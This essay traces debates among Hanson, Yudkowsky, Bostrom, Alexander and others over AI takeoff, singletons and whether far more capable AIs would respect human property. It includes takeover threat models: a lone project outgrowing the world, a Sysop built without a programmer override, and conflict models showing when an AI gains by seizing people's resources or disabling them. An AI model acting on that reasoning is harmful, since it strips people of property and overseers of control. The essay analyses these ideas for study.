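In "Total Nano Domination", posted on November 27, Yudkowsky accepted that dependence on trade makes local takeoff harder and asked what would remove that dependence. Engelbart had to buy chips from Intel and electricity from a power company, and he could not improve either himself. A group's gains compound only through the work it does itself. A group with self-replicating nanotechnology could do much more of its own work, since the technology could use atoms from its surroundings as parts and build solar cells for power. Yudkowsky guessed that somebody with a nanofactory and a library of designs might be able to take over the world, but that somebody with a modern computer sent back to 1950 could not, because they would have no factories to make more computers.

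Yudkowsky thought nanotechnology might arrive gradually. A machine might make 99% of its own parts and still need one expensive chip, and by the time one country could build a machine that made all of its own parts, others would be close behind. To show that a small lead matters more when one group can do its own manufacturing and research, he imagined uploaded minds running on nanocomputers at ten thousand times human speed. A team of them with one day's lead could do 27 years of thinking before its rivals started. He did not expect this future, and he noted that slower computers would remove the advantage.

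A reader commenting on *Total Nano Domination* asked how much of their research time people spend thinking rather than running experiments, and whether faster minds would get results from a particle accelerator any sooner. The objection also applies to AI research, because training a model takes computer time however fast the researcher thinks.

Hanson posted extracts from *Dreams of Autarky* the same day. In the comments he distinguished automation from self-sufficiency, since each group might automate one stage of production and send its products to the others. Yudkowsky replied that an ordinary computer does its own hard calculations, although sending them to distant specialised machines would cost very little. Computing has since moved closer to the arrangement Hanson described, with most people who use a large AI model sending their questions to somebody else's data centre.

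### Can a mind sell its improvements?

Two days later, in "Total Tech Wars", Hanson argued that people can turn a race into a war by expecting one. If a group believes its rivals mean to win everything, it will hide its discoveries and devote all its resources to beating them. He thought it far better for firms to seek profits and let themselves become interdependent, expecting others to do the same. But he conceded that a group could gain enormous wealth if it made the last breakthrough in uploading when computers were already cheap.

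Yudkowsky replied that expectations matter only for some technologies. Progress might be so smooth that nobody could win outright even by hoarding discoveries. If progress were steeper, a group might win by hoarding, but groups that shared their discoveries would stay roughly level. Hanson's warning would apply in that case, and Yudkowsky thought nanotechnology probably fit it. He believed AI was so hard to share, or so prone to sudden jumps, that one project could win even if everyone tried to cooperate.

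His next argument, in "Recursive Self-Improvement", was about the jumps. An investor who receives $10 a year from a bond and spends it has received $30 after three years. Her total return y grows in a straight line, y = mt, where t is time and m is the yearly payment. If she reinvests the interest, her rate of gain depends on how much she already has:

dy/dt = my

Here m is the interest rate, and the result is exponential growth. Yudkowsky thought human technology had grown in roughly this way while human brains stayed the same. An AI that redesigned its own methods of thinking would add another feedback loop, because its discoveries would also make it better at making discoveries. He expected such a system either to stall, like the compiler, or to explode, since moderate growth would need exactly the right rate of diminishing returns. He did not think anyone could describe a real self-improving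 AI by solving such equations.

If AIs all over the world improved AI research and sold one another the results, the world economy could take off as a whole, much as Hanson expected. The case for a local takeoff, in which one project outgrows the rest of the world, also depends on improvements being hard to trade, a claim Yudkowsky defended in "Permitted Possibilities and Locality".

Yudkowsky pointed out that nobody building an AI program in 2008 could buy learned knowledge and add it to the program. Developers sometimes shared data, but each program had to learn from it separately. Even two copies of the same program that saw an apple for the first time would form separate concepts of it, and would need a common language before they could exchange what they had learned. This would be much harder for programs with different designs, which would also struggle to use improvements to one another's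 code. An AI able to understand and adapt a rival's improvement could already do AI research, so he thought the takeoff would probably have begun before such trade became possible.

Yudkowsky's AI resembles one of Coase's firms, except that dealing with outsiders is so costly that the AI does all its thinking itself. His disagreement with Hanson was therefore largely about how much it would cost an AI to trade cognitive work with others.

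Yudkowsky added that people might be no better off even if the AIs traded improvements, because human brains could not install them. He compared humanity to a country in which no one can invest. So his fears for humanity did not depend on a single project winning.

### What a three-month lead is worth

Whether one project outgrows the rest of the world depends heavily on how much others can copy from it. Suppose a project starts with 1% of the world's capability and doubles every month, while the rest of the world doubles every year and learns nothing from it. After t months the project has 2^t units and everyone else has 99 × 2^(t/12). The two are equal when 2^(11t/12) = 99, after about seven months. After a year the project is about twenty times as capable as the rest of the world.

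Suppose rivals can always do what the project could do three months earlier. They grow as fast as it does, so if it doubles every month, its lead over each of them stays at 2^3, or eightfold. If it doubled only once a year, the same lag would give it a lead of 2^(3/12), or about 1.2-fold. In general, the lead is 2 raised to the power of the lag divided by the doubling time.

| Capability doubles every | Lead with a one-month lag | Lead with a three-month lag | Lead with a six-month lag |
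|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 1.06-fold | 1.2-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Month | 2-fold | 8-fold | 64-fold |
| Week | 20-fold | 8,000-fold | 67 million-fold |

The last two rows cover the range of Hanson's forecast for the next growth mode. If the economy doubled every week, a three-month delay in copying would give a leader an overwhelming advantage, so growth would be shared as Hanson expects only if copying sped up along with everything else. Some copying probably would speed up, since rivals would have AI to help them, but building chip factories and power stations might not speed up as much.

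A project with an eightfold lead over each rival could also still be less capable than all its rivals combined. If 99 other projects started at the same size as the leader and each now had an eighth of its capability, together they would have about twelve times as much. But capability may not add up in this way. Yudkowsky was thinking of differences like the one between chimpanzees and physicists, where no number of chimpanzees could do one physicist's work.

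### How far behind are the followers?

Developers can now start with knowledge that a model has already learned, which they could not do in 2008. They can use open-weight models, whose learned parameters anybody can download, run and build on. The time these models take to match the best closed ones is a rough measure of how quickly a lead in AI disappears.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long each major open model trailed the first publicly available closed model to reach its score. On December 3, 2026, the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. Several leading open models released since 2024 were between two and six months behind at launch.

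Other measurements are similar. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. In cybersecurity, Epoch AI found a lag of six to seven months in October 2026. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported a lag of four to seven months in the institute's own cybersecurity tests, down from six to ten during most of 2025.

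Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months, and that the length of task closed models can handle has doubled every 5.5 months. The formula for a lead then implies that closed models can handle tasks about 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as open models can. Task length has doubled faster for open models, every 3.9 months, which would close the gap if it continued.

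These results support Hanson's view of how quickly advances spread. By these measurements, open models have typically matched the best public closed models within two to ten months. Developers have also found ways around the barrier between different designs. They can copy a whole model or train another model on its outputs, a method called distillation that Epoch AI mentions as a way for followers to compete.

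Yudkowsky was closer to the truth about what kind of AI would come first. In *Dreams of Autarky*, Hanson suspected that software might become collectively much smarter than people long before anyone built a single module that could pass for a human in conversation. Yudkowsky doubted that specialized programs would together match human abilities, and thought an AI that could do biological research could also learn many other jobs. The leading systems of 2026 are general-purpose models that hold conversations, write software and help with research.

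The published lags also leave out any lead a company may hold with a private model. That lead matters most for a local takeoff, because a company that behaved like UberTool would keep its best model private. Raschka compares models available to the public, and notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones.

### How much AI research can AI do?

A private lead would be most likely to grow if a company's AI greatly sped up the company's own research. In the pilot study for *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), the research group METR randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to speed up a model-training script. Those using Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. A company that withheld its newest model might gain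 a similar advantage over rivals using an older one, although the speed-up may be smaller across research as a whole than on a single task with a clear score.

Models have done worse at inventing methods on their own. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether models could match the gains from a recent human invention they had never seen, a technique that trains a model on its own mistakes. Even with thousands of dollars' worth of computing for experiments, the models' best efforts achieved 15% of the human method's gain. This counts against the idea that AI had closed Yudkowsky's loop by October 2026, since people still supplied some of the important ideas.

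That could change quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most useful for AI research are also becoming harder to measure. Outsiders might therefore be slow to notice if a company began to pull ahead through automated research.

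## Why did some transhumanists want a single power above the market?

If one project outgrew the world economy, nothing in the market could restrain it. That prospect was alarming to a group that had made "spontaneous order" one of its principles. Yet from about 2000, a few transhumanists, including Yudkowsky and Bostrom, argued that a single power above the market might be necessary. They feared that unrestrained competition among superhuman minds could end in war or in the loss of most of what people value.

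### The Sysop

Yudkowsky called his version the "Sysop", after the system operator who runs a shared computer. It would be a superintelligence that protected people from each other and otherwise left them alone.

In March 2000 Yudkowsky defended the idea on the Extropians list against a member called den Otter, who preferred to upload himself and rely on his own strength. Yudkowsky asked what would happen if a thousand people did the same, expanded onto their own hardware and met as rivals in space. They would all be safe if defence had an absolute advantage over attack, but he thought that was very unlikely, given history. If attack had the advantage, they would fight until one of them owned everything.

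He thought none of them should want that gamble, because a mind with a thousand times as much matter would not have a thousand times as much fun. Economists call this diminishing marginal utility. Suppose owning the whole solar system is ten times as good as owning a thousandth of it. A one-in-a-thousand chance of owning it all is then worth only a hundredth as much as a guaranteed thousandth.

The thousand would therefore do better with a peace treaty. Since they could not trust a human judge or any process run by humans, Yudkowsky wanted a machine to enforce it. The Sysop would divide resources equally and keep the peace in software, where attackers need not have the advantage they have in physical space. Miller and Drexler had relied on the same feature of software to prevent theft between programs, but they used fixed rules rather than a mind.

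Yudkowsky's description of the idea changed over the next two years. He told den Otter that a Sysop would almost certainly become necessary, and that if so, the rational course was to build one as fast as possible and deploy it at once. In March 2001 he called the Sysop his prediction of what a friendly superintelligence would choose, and said that such an AI would drop the arrangement if it proved unnecessary. That December he wrote that it was "a *prediction*, not a *decision*". The later description is easier to defend, but it leaves the choice entirely to the AI instead of to people.

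### Who could know enough to rule?

Den Otter asked who would monitor the Sysop. He compared it to a government that implanted a chip in everyone to correct harmful behaviour, and guessed that most of the list would object. Yudkowsky agreed that the chip would be unacceptable if humans ran it. He wrote that transhumanists distrusted government because it had a terrible record, and that it had this record because evolution had made people corruptible. An AI, he argued, would have no such history. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) examined at much greater length how an AI's psychology might differ from a human's.

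This addresses the worry about corruption but not about mistakes. When den Otter suggested that a simple glitch could change the Sysop's mind, Yudkowsky accepted full responsibility for estimating how likely that was. He had considered giving the programmers an override but decided against it because he thought the anxiety it would cause outweighed the danger of not having one.

Brian Atkins of the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, asked what stable future there could be apart from a Sysop or total death. In August 2001, the Swedish transhumanist Anders Sandberg answered that enlightened despots "make bad rulers because they cannot exist". They would need accurate information about everybody's preferences, which no human ruler can have. An AI ruler would have to process about as much information as the whole of society, so it would itself be a sizeable part of society and would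 need watching too. It would also have to grow to keep ahead whenever anything else became more complex. Sandberg concluded that either growth would have to stop or society would spend most of its resources monitoring itself.

The argument closely resembles Hayek's case against planners, but Sandberg did not cite Hayek. As an alternative, he proposed a "selforganised critical state", a term borrowed from physics, in which disasters happen and countermeasures emerge. He also argued that no finite computation could identify every threat, so a Sysop would have to either forbid a great deal or let some dangers through.

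Atkins replied that a Sysop need only be as intelligent as the most intelligent thing under its protection. It could simulate anything new, store the result for next time, and send copies of itself wherever society spread. Its cost would then be fairly stable, like the cost of electricity or government today. Atkins compared the Sysop to the United States Constitution, which prevents certain things without limiting what people build on top of it.

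That comparison is the best part of the reply. Hayek's planner fails because he must decide who gets the tin, and a Sysop that only prevented violence would not have to decide that. Hayek also wanted a small government that enforced general rules. But Yudkowsky's Sysop would also divide resources and would have to know what each person consented to, so it would still need some local knowledge. Storing assessments would help with a million copies of one program, but less with minds that keep learning, because an old assessment may no longer fit them.

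Other members disliked the idea of a guardian, however well informed. The writer Damien Broderick suggested names such as "Custodian" and "Steward", but said the idea was still rather offensive under any of them. Yudkowsky objected that these words implied human authority. In his view, a superintelligence with no wish to boss anyone around could be as reliable a safeguard as a law of physics. Another member, Gordon Worley, had a version in which the controlling process was not conscious. Yudkowsky acknowledged that people might find this less threatening, but he thought it less plausible.

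### Bostrom's argument from evolution

Bostrom's case for a single power does not depend on anyone starting a war. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, which he circulated in draft in May 2001, Bostrom (2004) argues against the belief that evolution and technology will keep producing good things because they have done so until now. Even if life died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it arose, observers would exist only on the others, and they would see an unbroken record of success in their own past. He adds that even a trend that was reliable in the past could end.

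He then considers what free competition would select for among minds that can copy themselves. Citing Hanson, he accepts that unlimited copying would push incomes down to subsistence. He adds that a guaranteed income for every copy would soon bankrupt whoever paid it. The number of copies could grow exponentially, but resources would grow only polynomially, even if civilisation spread in all directions at the speed of light.

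In one of Bostrom's scenarios, uploads start to hire out parts of their own thinking. An upload stops doing arithmetic because it can buy time from "Arithmetic-Modules Inc.", then rents a language module, and finally pays an executive module to run its life. Uploads that keep doing these tasks themselves gradually lose out to those that outsource them. In the end there may be no whole minds left, and perhaps no consciousness. Bostrom calls the result an uninhabited society, with great wealth but nobody to benefit from it.

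How far this outsourcing goes depends on how well modules work together without being tailored to each other. If they need tailoring, something like a human mind may remain the most efficient unit, just as firms survive where dealing with outsiders costs too much. Coase made that argument about firms in a 1937 paper, which Bostrom cites as background. Bostrom thinks human-like minds could remain competitive, but sees no compelling reason to be confident that they would.

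In his other scenario, the workers stay conscious but have no fun. People enjoy music, games and friendship because these tastes helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. In a world of copies, the fittest might be those who work without a break to improve "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

Bostrom takes seriously the hope that play would survive because it serves as a signal. A peacock's tail is useless except as proof that the bird is healthy enough to grow it, and jokes and poems may advertise human minds in the same way. But uploads would not need to attract mates, and an auditor could inspect a mind directly, as lenders now check bank statements instead of judging a borrower by his watch. Some displays also have no value in themselves, such as the Kwakiutl practice in the American Northwest of destroying one's own wealth in public to show standing.

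### Why only a singleton?

Bostrom argues that laws against creating joyless workers would not be enough, because some people alive today would willingly copy themselves and give up leisure. He thinks it would be better to change what competition rewards, for instance by taxing outsourcing and subsidising minds that enjoy their lives.

He asks why people would not simply pay for this themselves, as they pay for other things they value. He answers that the efficient might rob the rest, and that values may drift over time. His third answer comes from economics textbooks: if a million people all want joyful minds to exist in the far future, each can leave the expense to the others, so nobody pays.

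A single country could impose such a tax, but Bostrom expects that it would fall behind countries that did not. Selection would resume among states instead of individuals. Suppose one economy doubles every month and another, which taxes work to pay for play, takes 10% longer to double. If they start equal, the first will be ten times as large as the second after about three years. Governments that foresaw this might abandon the tax before anyone overtook them. Only a singleton could keep the tax, because it would have no outside competitors.

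The slower country in this example is still growing, however, so it can lose share without dying out. Bostrom admits that joyful minds might survive indefinitely if their rivals never took their property, although he doubts the rivals would hold off forever. He would call even that outcome a disaster, because the rivals would use up space and matter that could have supported better lives. The argument therefore depends partly on how bad one thinks it is that those better lives never exist.

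The argument also depends on a very broad definition. Bostrom's singleton could be a democratic world government, a superintelligent machine, a dictatorship, a stable alliance of leading powers, or a shared moral code that enforces itself. This makes it almost true by definition that only a singleton could control evolution everywhere, and the conclusion gives no reason to prefer a machine to an alliance. Bostrom does not claim that the bleak scenarios are likely. He warns that creating a singleton could increase the risk of a permanent global tyranny, and in *What is a singleton?* (2006) he writes that singletons could be good, bad or neutral.

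### "Singletons Rule OK"

The day after Hanson's "Total Tech Wars" appeared in November 2008, Yudkowsky replied in "Singletons Rule OK" that he found a future *without* a singleton obviously abhorrent. His reasons came largely from Hanson's own work. In papers on space colonisation, Hanson had described a race to "burn the cosmic commons", in which colonists use up whatever they reach to send out more colonists. Yudkowsky expected most minds in such a race to become little more than machines for spreading, and to waste much of what they had on defence.

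His remedy kept a place for markets. He wanted, among other things, a central system of property rights, so that somebody could sell the universe to the highest bidder instead of leaving it to whoever arrived first. He also wanted a power able to stop a sadist from torturing captive minds in a private star system. If no AI improved fast enough to take over, he would settle for a constitutional operating system created by uploads and ultimately controlled by majority vote.

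Hanson answered that it was not obvious people would reject a singleton if they could choose which sort to have. He was more worried about the war it might take to create one. An AI project that announced a plan to take over the world could provoke serious conflict even if its AI could never succeed. He added that he might well join Yudkowsky's coalition if he accepted Yudkowsky's assumptions about AI.

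Readers of *Singletons Rule OK* argued about whether power corrupts. One commenter preferred competing powers, even if their conflicts caused many casualties, arguing that a tyrant would sooner or later seize control of any singleton, leaving little hope of restoring freedom. Another replied that Lord Acton's saying, "absolute power corrupts absolutely", applied to humans.

A third reader suggested that a hundred neighbours could stop the sadist without a central power by threatening him with giant lasers. Someone objected that punishing others uses up resources, so minds selected only for growth would not do it. They added that a shared code of punishment was one of Bostrom's examples of a singleton. The reader replied that the punishers could seize the culprit's resources, and that if the term was that broad, the world already had a singleton and nobody would mind keeping it.

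### From Disneyland to Moloch

Bostrom returned to the idea of an uninhabited society in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he discusses multipolar futures and calls such a society "a Disneyland with no children". Scott Alexander quotes the passage and agrees with it in *Growing Children For Bostrom’s Disneyland* (2014). He argues that harsh competition among minds that can edit themselves would eliminate love, art and hobbies, because none of them maximises output. Hanson was less gloomy about such a future, and Alexander says he told Hanson that this was crazy.

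Later that year, Alexander published the best-known version of this worry in an essay called "Meditations on Moloch". He took the name of Moloch, a god of child sacrifice, from a poem by Allen Ginsberg and used it for systems whose members all hate them but cannot leave.

One of his examples is a lake shared by fish farms. Suppose, using invented figures, that there are a hundred farms, the waste from each costs every farm $10 a month, and a filter costs $300 a month. If all hundred farmers bought filters, each would save $1,000 a month and come out $700 ahead. But a farmer who buys one alone saves himself only $10, so he has no financial reason to go first.

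Alexander thinks such traps have not already ruined everything because of spare resources, physical limits, the need to please customers and voters, and coordination through bodies such as governments and guilds. He expects technology to weaken these protections. A coffee plantation must offer terms that its pickers will accept, but only until a robot can pick the coffee. A country that isolated itself from the competition would fall to those that had not. He concludes that the only lasting escape is to put a superintelligence that shares human values, which he calls a "Gardener", in charge of the entire universe.

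Unlike Sandberg, Alexander criticized the free-market tradition by name. He rejected the idea of spontaneous order and described any good these processes had done as a lucky by-product that they could just as easily destroy later.

### Did they keep the market model and reverse its value?

Alexander largely kept the free marketeers' picture of competition and changed only the opinion of it. In both his essay and More's *Order Without Orderers*, people follow their own incentives and produce an order nobody designed. Alexander expects that order to destroy the people in it, whereas More thought they would benefit.

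The free-market explanation is partly right about Bostrom, who cites Hanson on uploads and space colonisation and thanks him for comments. But Bostrom also draws on Malthus, evolutionary biology and the theory of public goods, none of which belongs to the free-market right. His conclusion doesn't require an unregulated economy either. Even if every country taxed and regulated heavily, countries would still compete with one another, and Bostrom would still predict that the most single-minded would win. His argument does require that no authority stands above states, which is an old idea in the study of international politics.

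Yudkowsky's first argument for the Sysop is about weapons and has even less to do with markets. Free-market influence is easier to see in his choice of ruler. He still shared the Extropians' low opinion of government, and blamed its failings on human nature. Someone who thinks people need a sovereign, but trusts no human institution with the job, has reason to look for a sovereign that is not human.

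The assumption that competition eliminates anyone who gives up an advantage is also open to doubt. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply on the blog Nintil, argues that Alexander seems to treat people as 100% selfish, and that niceness could still triumph if they were 95% selfish. This is a fair point about fish farmers, but it is weaker for minds that can be copied, because a few ruthless ones could soon outnumber everyone else unless the others acted together to stop them.

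### What the choice leaves out

People often act together with no sovereign over them. Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist and joint winner of the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, studied communities that share pastures, fisheries and irrigation water. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she criticised writers who saw a powerful state or private ownership as the only ways to save a shared resource.

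One of her cases was the inshore fishery at Alanya in Turkey. The fishers had been fighting over the best spots, so they listed the sites, drew lots for them each September and moved along one site every day, which gave everyone a turn at the good ones. A man who stayed too long would meet the next man arriving to claim the spot, so the fishers enforced the rule themselves with almost no effort. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 barred anyone from grazing more cows on the common pasture than he could feed through the winter.

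Ostrom found that such arrangements last where members can tell who belongs, watch one another, change the rules and punish a first offence lightly. Alexander's lake meets these conditions very well, but uploads would meet them badly, since one member could become a million overnight. Uploads would first need a rule about who may make copies, which Ostrom's villages never needed. Her work is therefore good evidence against the general claim that only a sovereign can stop destructive competition, but much weaker evidence about the particular competitors Bostrom had in mind.

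Ordinary politics also received little attention. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) complained that the Singularity Institute ignored the political process, and quoted its prediction that any rules Congress adopted for AI would be "completely unworkable". Bostrom was more open to politics, and thought a series of catastrophes might speed up international initiatives. But he discussed such initiatives mainly as routes to a singleton, and said little about agreements that restrict one dangerous practice and leave states otherwise independent. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, for example, restricted chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and discouraged countries from staying out by limiting trade with them.

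### Miller and Yudkowsky in 2025

Mark Miller, who had designed agoric systems with Drexler, debated Yudkowsky for four hours in 2025. According to the summary in the Lifeboat Foundation's *ASI Risks*, Yudkowsky wanted an international treaty banning everyone from building superintelligence. Miller argued that this would make a superintelligent singleton more likely, and he considered a singleton the greatest danger. He wanted to spread power widely and preserve human institutions as AI develops.

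Their topics included seL4, the core of an operating system whose designers proved mathematically that its code does what they specified, and Rowhammer, an attack that corrupts a computer's memory by repeatedly reading neighbouring cells. seL4 is progress towards Miller's old hope of unbreakable boundaries between programs. But a proof about code assumes that the chip works as its makers say, so it can't rule out attacks like Rowhammer, which exploits a flaw in some chips.

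In 2000 Yudkowsky wanted a machine to hold the power because he did not trust governments, but by 2026 he wanted governments to prevent such a machine. According to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), a report on his online debate that January with More, Sandberg and Natasha Vita-More, he regards friendly AI as a failed project because nobody can inspect the reasoning of today's models. He now wanted the United States and China to be ready to bomb data centres in countries that broke the treaty.

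The other side's position had changed less. Mindplex reports a counterproposal to Yudkowsky's treaty, a "technological immune system" of many imperfect defences, such as vaccines against engineered diseases. Sandberg had recommended something similar in 2001, when he expected countermeasures to emerge after each disaster. An immune system learns from infections that the body survives, so the proposal depends on humanity surviving its first serious failure with a superintelligence, and Yudkowsky thinks there is almost no chance of that.

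## Would far more capable AIs respect human property?

Hanson advised people who would lose their jobs to uploads to live on capital. That works only if minds far more capable than people keep honouring people's titles to shares and land. A singleton with suitable goals could guarantee those titles, but Hanson did not expect one. He thought the institutions that already keep the peace between strangers could protect those titles.

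### Hanson's case for shared law

In 1994 Hanson compared a revolt by uploads to one by short people, who could kill all the tall people if they coordinated. They don't, partly because they have close friends who are tall, and partly because another group, such as blond people, might be the next target. Violence is more common between groups that live apart, such as neighbouring nations, and slaves have often rebelled. Hanson therefore advised against banishing uploads to space or the seas, taxing them especially heavily or treating them as property. He added in a footnote that a similar argument applied to any AI capable of wanting to revolt.

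The comparison depends on short people having little in common except their height. A million copies of one AI, however, would have the same goals, good reason to trust one another, and no need to fear becoming the next target.

Hanson went further in 2009, arguing that people should care more about whether robots keep the law than about what robots value. When he asked his students what sort of robots they would like, most wanted weak, stupid ones that would stay lower in status. Hanson thought this was as misguided as preferring sickly immigrants. Someone who has to move abroad looks for a country where theft is rare, goods are cheap and employers want her skills. If she is retired, she can mostly ignore the job market. Hanson reasoned that once robots are vastly more capable than people, humanity will be like the retiree, with few skills to sell and a strong interest in neighbours who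 respect property.

He hoped robots would need law to keep the peace among themselves and would use the same law with people. But he allowed that robots with votes might change the law, and that very unhappy robots might revolt.

One reader replied that if engineers can make robots value obedience to the law, they can presumably give them other values too, such as non-violence. Another thought fair markets had existed only where somebody stopped the powerful from cheating, so the law would need effective ways to prevent anyone from centralising power. A blogger who mostly agreed with Hanson gave a better reason for relying on law rather than values. Outsiders can find out whether a company gave its workers their toilet breaks, but can hardly judge whether all its decisions reflect good values, and a superhuman mind would be even harder to judge. The blogger conceded that values would matter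 most if one AI quickly took control of everything.

Hanson returned to the subject in *Seek Peace, Not Values*, a reply to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had warned that people might not survive an AI that was merely indifferent to them. Hanson dismissed the fear of strangers as a leftover from tribal life. He said that people who feared rich robots would outbid them for scarce things, such as houses with sea views, should hope for robots with different tastes, such as a preference for mountains. He thought modest savings and secure property could support many descendants if the goal was only to survive.

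The remaining risks were war and theft. Hanson pointed out that nations have reduced both mainly by making commitments and monitoring each other, which requires little sympathy. He recommended that people and robots live among each other, under institutions that formally distinguish between them as little as possible.

European settlers in North America are a difficult case for this argument. They upheld property law among themselves while taking land from the people who already lived there. Powerful parties may need law to deal with one another without having to extend it to the weak. Hanson's advice about common institutions would help somewhat, because an AI that wanted to cancel human claims would first have to separate them from the claims of other AIs. But if a share register records which owners are human, separating them is easy.

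### Moravec's obedient companies

Hans Moravec, the roboticist who commented on Hanson's upload paper, had already described another way to keep robots tied to human owners. In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) observed that a firm can replace its workers with something more efficient, but under present law its owners remain unless they sell. Even a fully automated company would therefore keep paying its shareholders.

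He doubted that most people would tolerate a small class of hereditary capitalists. He expected them to vote for taxes on robot industries and to receive the money as pensions, with the retirement age gradually falling towards birth. Robots would have no vote. Their companies could own property and make contracts, as corporations do today, but would have no right to life, and competition or a court could close them down.

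Moravec gave two reasons why such companies would obey the law. People could punish a company that broke it, if necessary with force bought from other companies. People could also build the law into the companies' goals. He suggested including all of corporate law, with human rights and antitrust provisions, so that the companies would have "no desire to cheat". Further clauses would oblige them to act together against any outlaw.

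He acknowledged that the companies might find creative interpretations of their laws, which people would then have to correct. He also expected that, in competing for customers, the companies would learn enough about human psychology to steer people "like adults redirecting toddlers". This is a serious problem for a scheme that relies on voters, since the companies would have an interest in how people vote on taxes.

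Moravec expected the laws to have little effect in space. Company divisions whose parent firms had failed would redesign themselves without direction from human voters, and would rarely meet a situation to which their old laws applied. An entity there that fell behind its neighbours would probably be "eaten", its matter and energy reorganised for another's purposes. He thought this might also routinely happen to people who stayed too long on Earth before joining the competition. The laws of the remaining companies might have to include a planetary defence.

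Human income is safe in Moravec's scenario because voters tax the companies and engineers choose the companies' goals. This protection depends little on free-market economics. People don't need anything to trade if the engineers succeed, and owning shares alone is unlikely to protect anyone if they fail.

### What comparative advantage leaves out

A common reply is that AIs would leave people alone because they would benefit from trading with them. This reply relies on David Ricardo's early nineteenth-century theory of comparative advantage. His argument is correct, but it concerns trade between parties who each keep what they own.

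Suppose an AI can make 100 loaves of bread or 1,000 computer chips in an hour, and a person can make one loaf or one chip. The AI gives up ten chips for each loaf it bakes, while the person gives up only one. If the person bakes a loaf and trades it to the AI for more than one chip but fewer than ten, both gain. The AI does best by giving barely more than one chip, which leaves it almost nine chips better off.

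The person also uses land, energy and materials during that hour. If these resources could run the AI for another 2% of an hour, it could make 20 chips. Taking the resources would therefore gain the AI 11 chips more than buying the loaf, before subtracting any losses from a fight. Ricardo's argument does not rule out the AI taking them.

The table shows what happens as the AI improves, if a person's upkeep could still run it for 2% of an hour.

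| The AI's output in an hour | Most it can gain by buying a loaf | What it could make with the person's upkeep |
|---|---|---|
| 100 loaves or 1,000 chips | 9 chips | 20 chips |
| 1,000 loaves or 10,000 chips | 9 chips | 200 chips |
| 100 loaves or 10,000 chips | 99 chips | 200 chips |

If the AI becomes ten times better at both jobs, trade is worth no more to it than before, but the person's resources are worth ten times as much. If it improves only at making chips, the gain from trade grows too, but the AI still gains about twice as much by taking the person's resources. Trade is better for the AI only if it has little use for what people consume, or if taking that would use up a lot of its own resources.

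People who have retired on their capital have even less to offer, because they sell no labour. They can sell their assets, but an AI gains from buying an asset instead of taking it only if something makes taking it difficult or risky.

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), Yudkowsky answers people who think the solar system is large enough for superintelligences to leave Earth alone. Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light, so a superintelligence that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose that fraction of the light by leaving a gap for Earth. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77.18, and Yudkowsky points out that Arnault will not send someone $77.18 just because he can afford it.

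The comparison shows that being able to spare something is not by itself a reason to give it away. But it assumes that the sunlight already belongs to the superintelligence, which is the point in dispute. If Earth's light belongs to humans, the closer comparison is Arnault taking $77.18 from strangers, which he does not do. An AI that cared about people even slightly might also leave them so little sunlight, so the argument depends on the AI not caring at all or having some other reason to remove them.

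*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* quotes Yudkowsky as saying that Ricardo's law does not guarantee that horses will stay out of the glue factory once cars arrive, or that Europeans could grow richer by trading with Native Americans than by taking their land. Horses could still pull carts after 1920, but for many owners the work was no longer worth the cost of the feed.

### When does taking pay?

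From the late 1980s onwards, Jack Hirshleifer and Stergios Skaperdas developed some of the best-known economic models of parties who can either produce things or take them. The agents in these models weigh costs against benefits much as Becker's do, but nobody guarantees their property.

In a simple version, an AI and humanity each divide their resources between production and fighting. They then split everything produced according to how well they fought. If the AI puts F₁ into fighting and people put in F₂, the AI's share is

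aF₁ / (aF₁ + F₂)

where a is the number of times more effective the AI's fighting effort is. Each side chooses its effort to make its own income as large as possible, given what the other does. As long as each can afford the effort this requires, the two sides together spend half of all their resources on fighting, and the AI's share comes to √a / (1 + √a).

Suppose people start with 300 units of resources and the AI with 100, and that each unit put into production yields one unit of income.

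| Situation | AI's income | People's income |
|---|---|---|
| Secure property | 100 | 300 |
| Fighting, with both equally effective | 100 | 100 |
| Fighting, with the AI 100 times as effective | 182 | 18 |
| Fighting, with the AI 10,000 times as effective | 198 | 2 |

When people and the AI are equally effective at fighting, people lose two thirds of their income and the AI gains nothing. The poorer side can compete with the richer one because it has more to gain from the other's output than from its own, a result Hirshleifer called the paradox of power. An AI that is much better at fighting gains a great deal, even though half of all resources are wasted, partly because people began with more. If each side started with 200, the AI would earn 200 under secure property and could never quite match that by fighting.

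Skaperdas showed in 1992 that even parties without property rights need not fight. If arming a little hardly changes who wins, both may do better by putting all their resources into production. That is encouraging where attacks are ineffective, but a very capable AI might be good at finding effective ones. The calculation above also assumes that people survive to contest every round. A single attack that disabled them permanently would leave them with nothing, and the AI would not have to keep fighting.

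### Salib and Goldstein's proposal

If people can make peace more beneficial to an AI than fighting, the AI need not share their values to leave them alone. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that the way to do this is to give AIs property of their own. Their argument concerns AIs that make long-term plans and have goals that only partly match people's. These AIs would have roughly human ability, though they could be considerably more or less capable.

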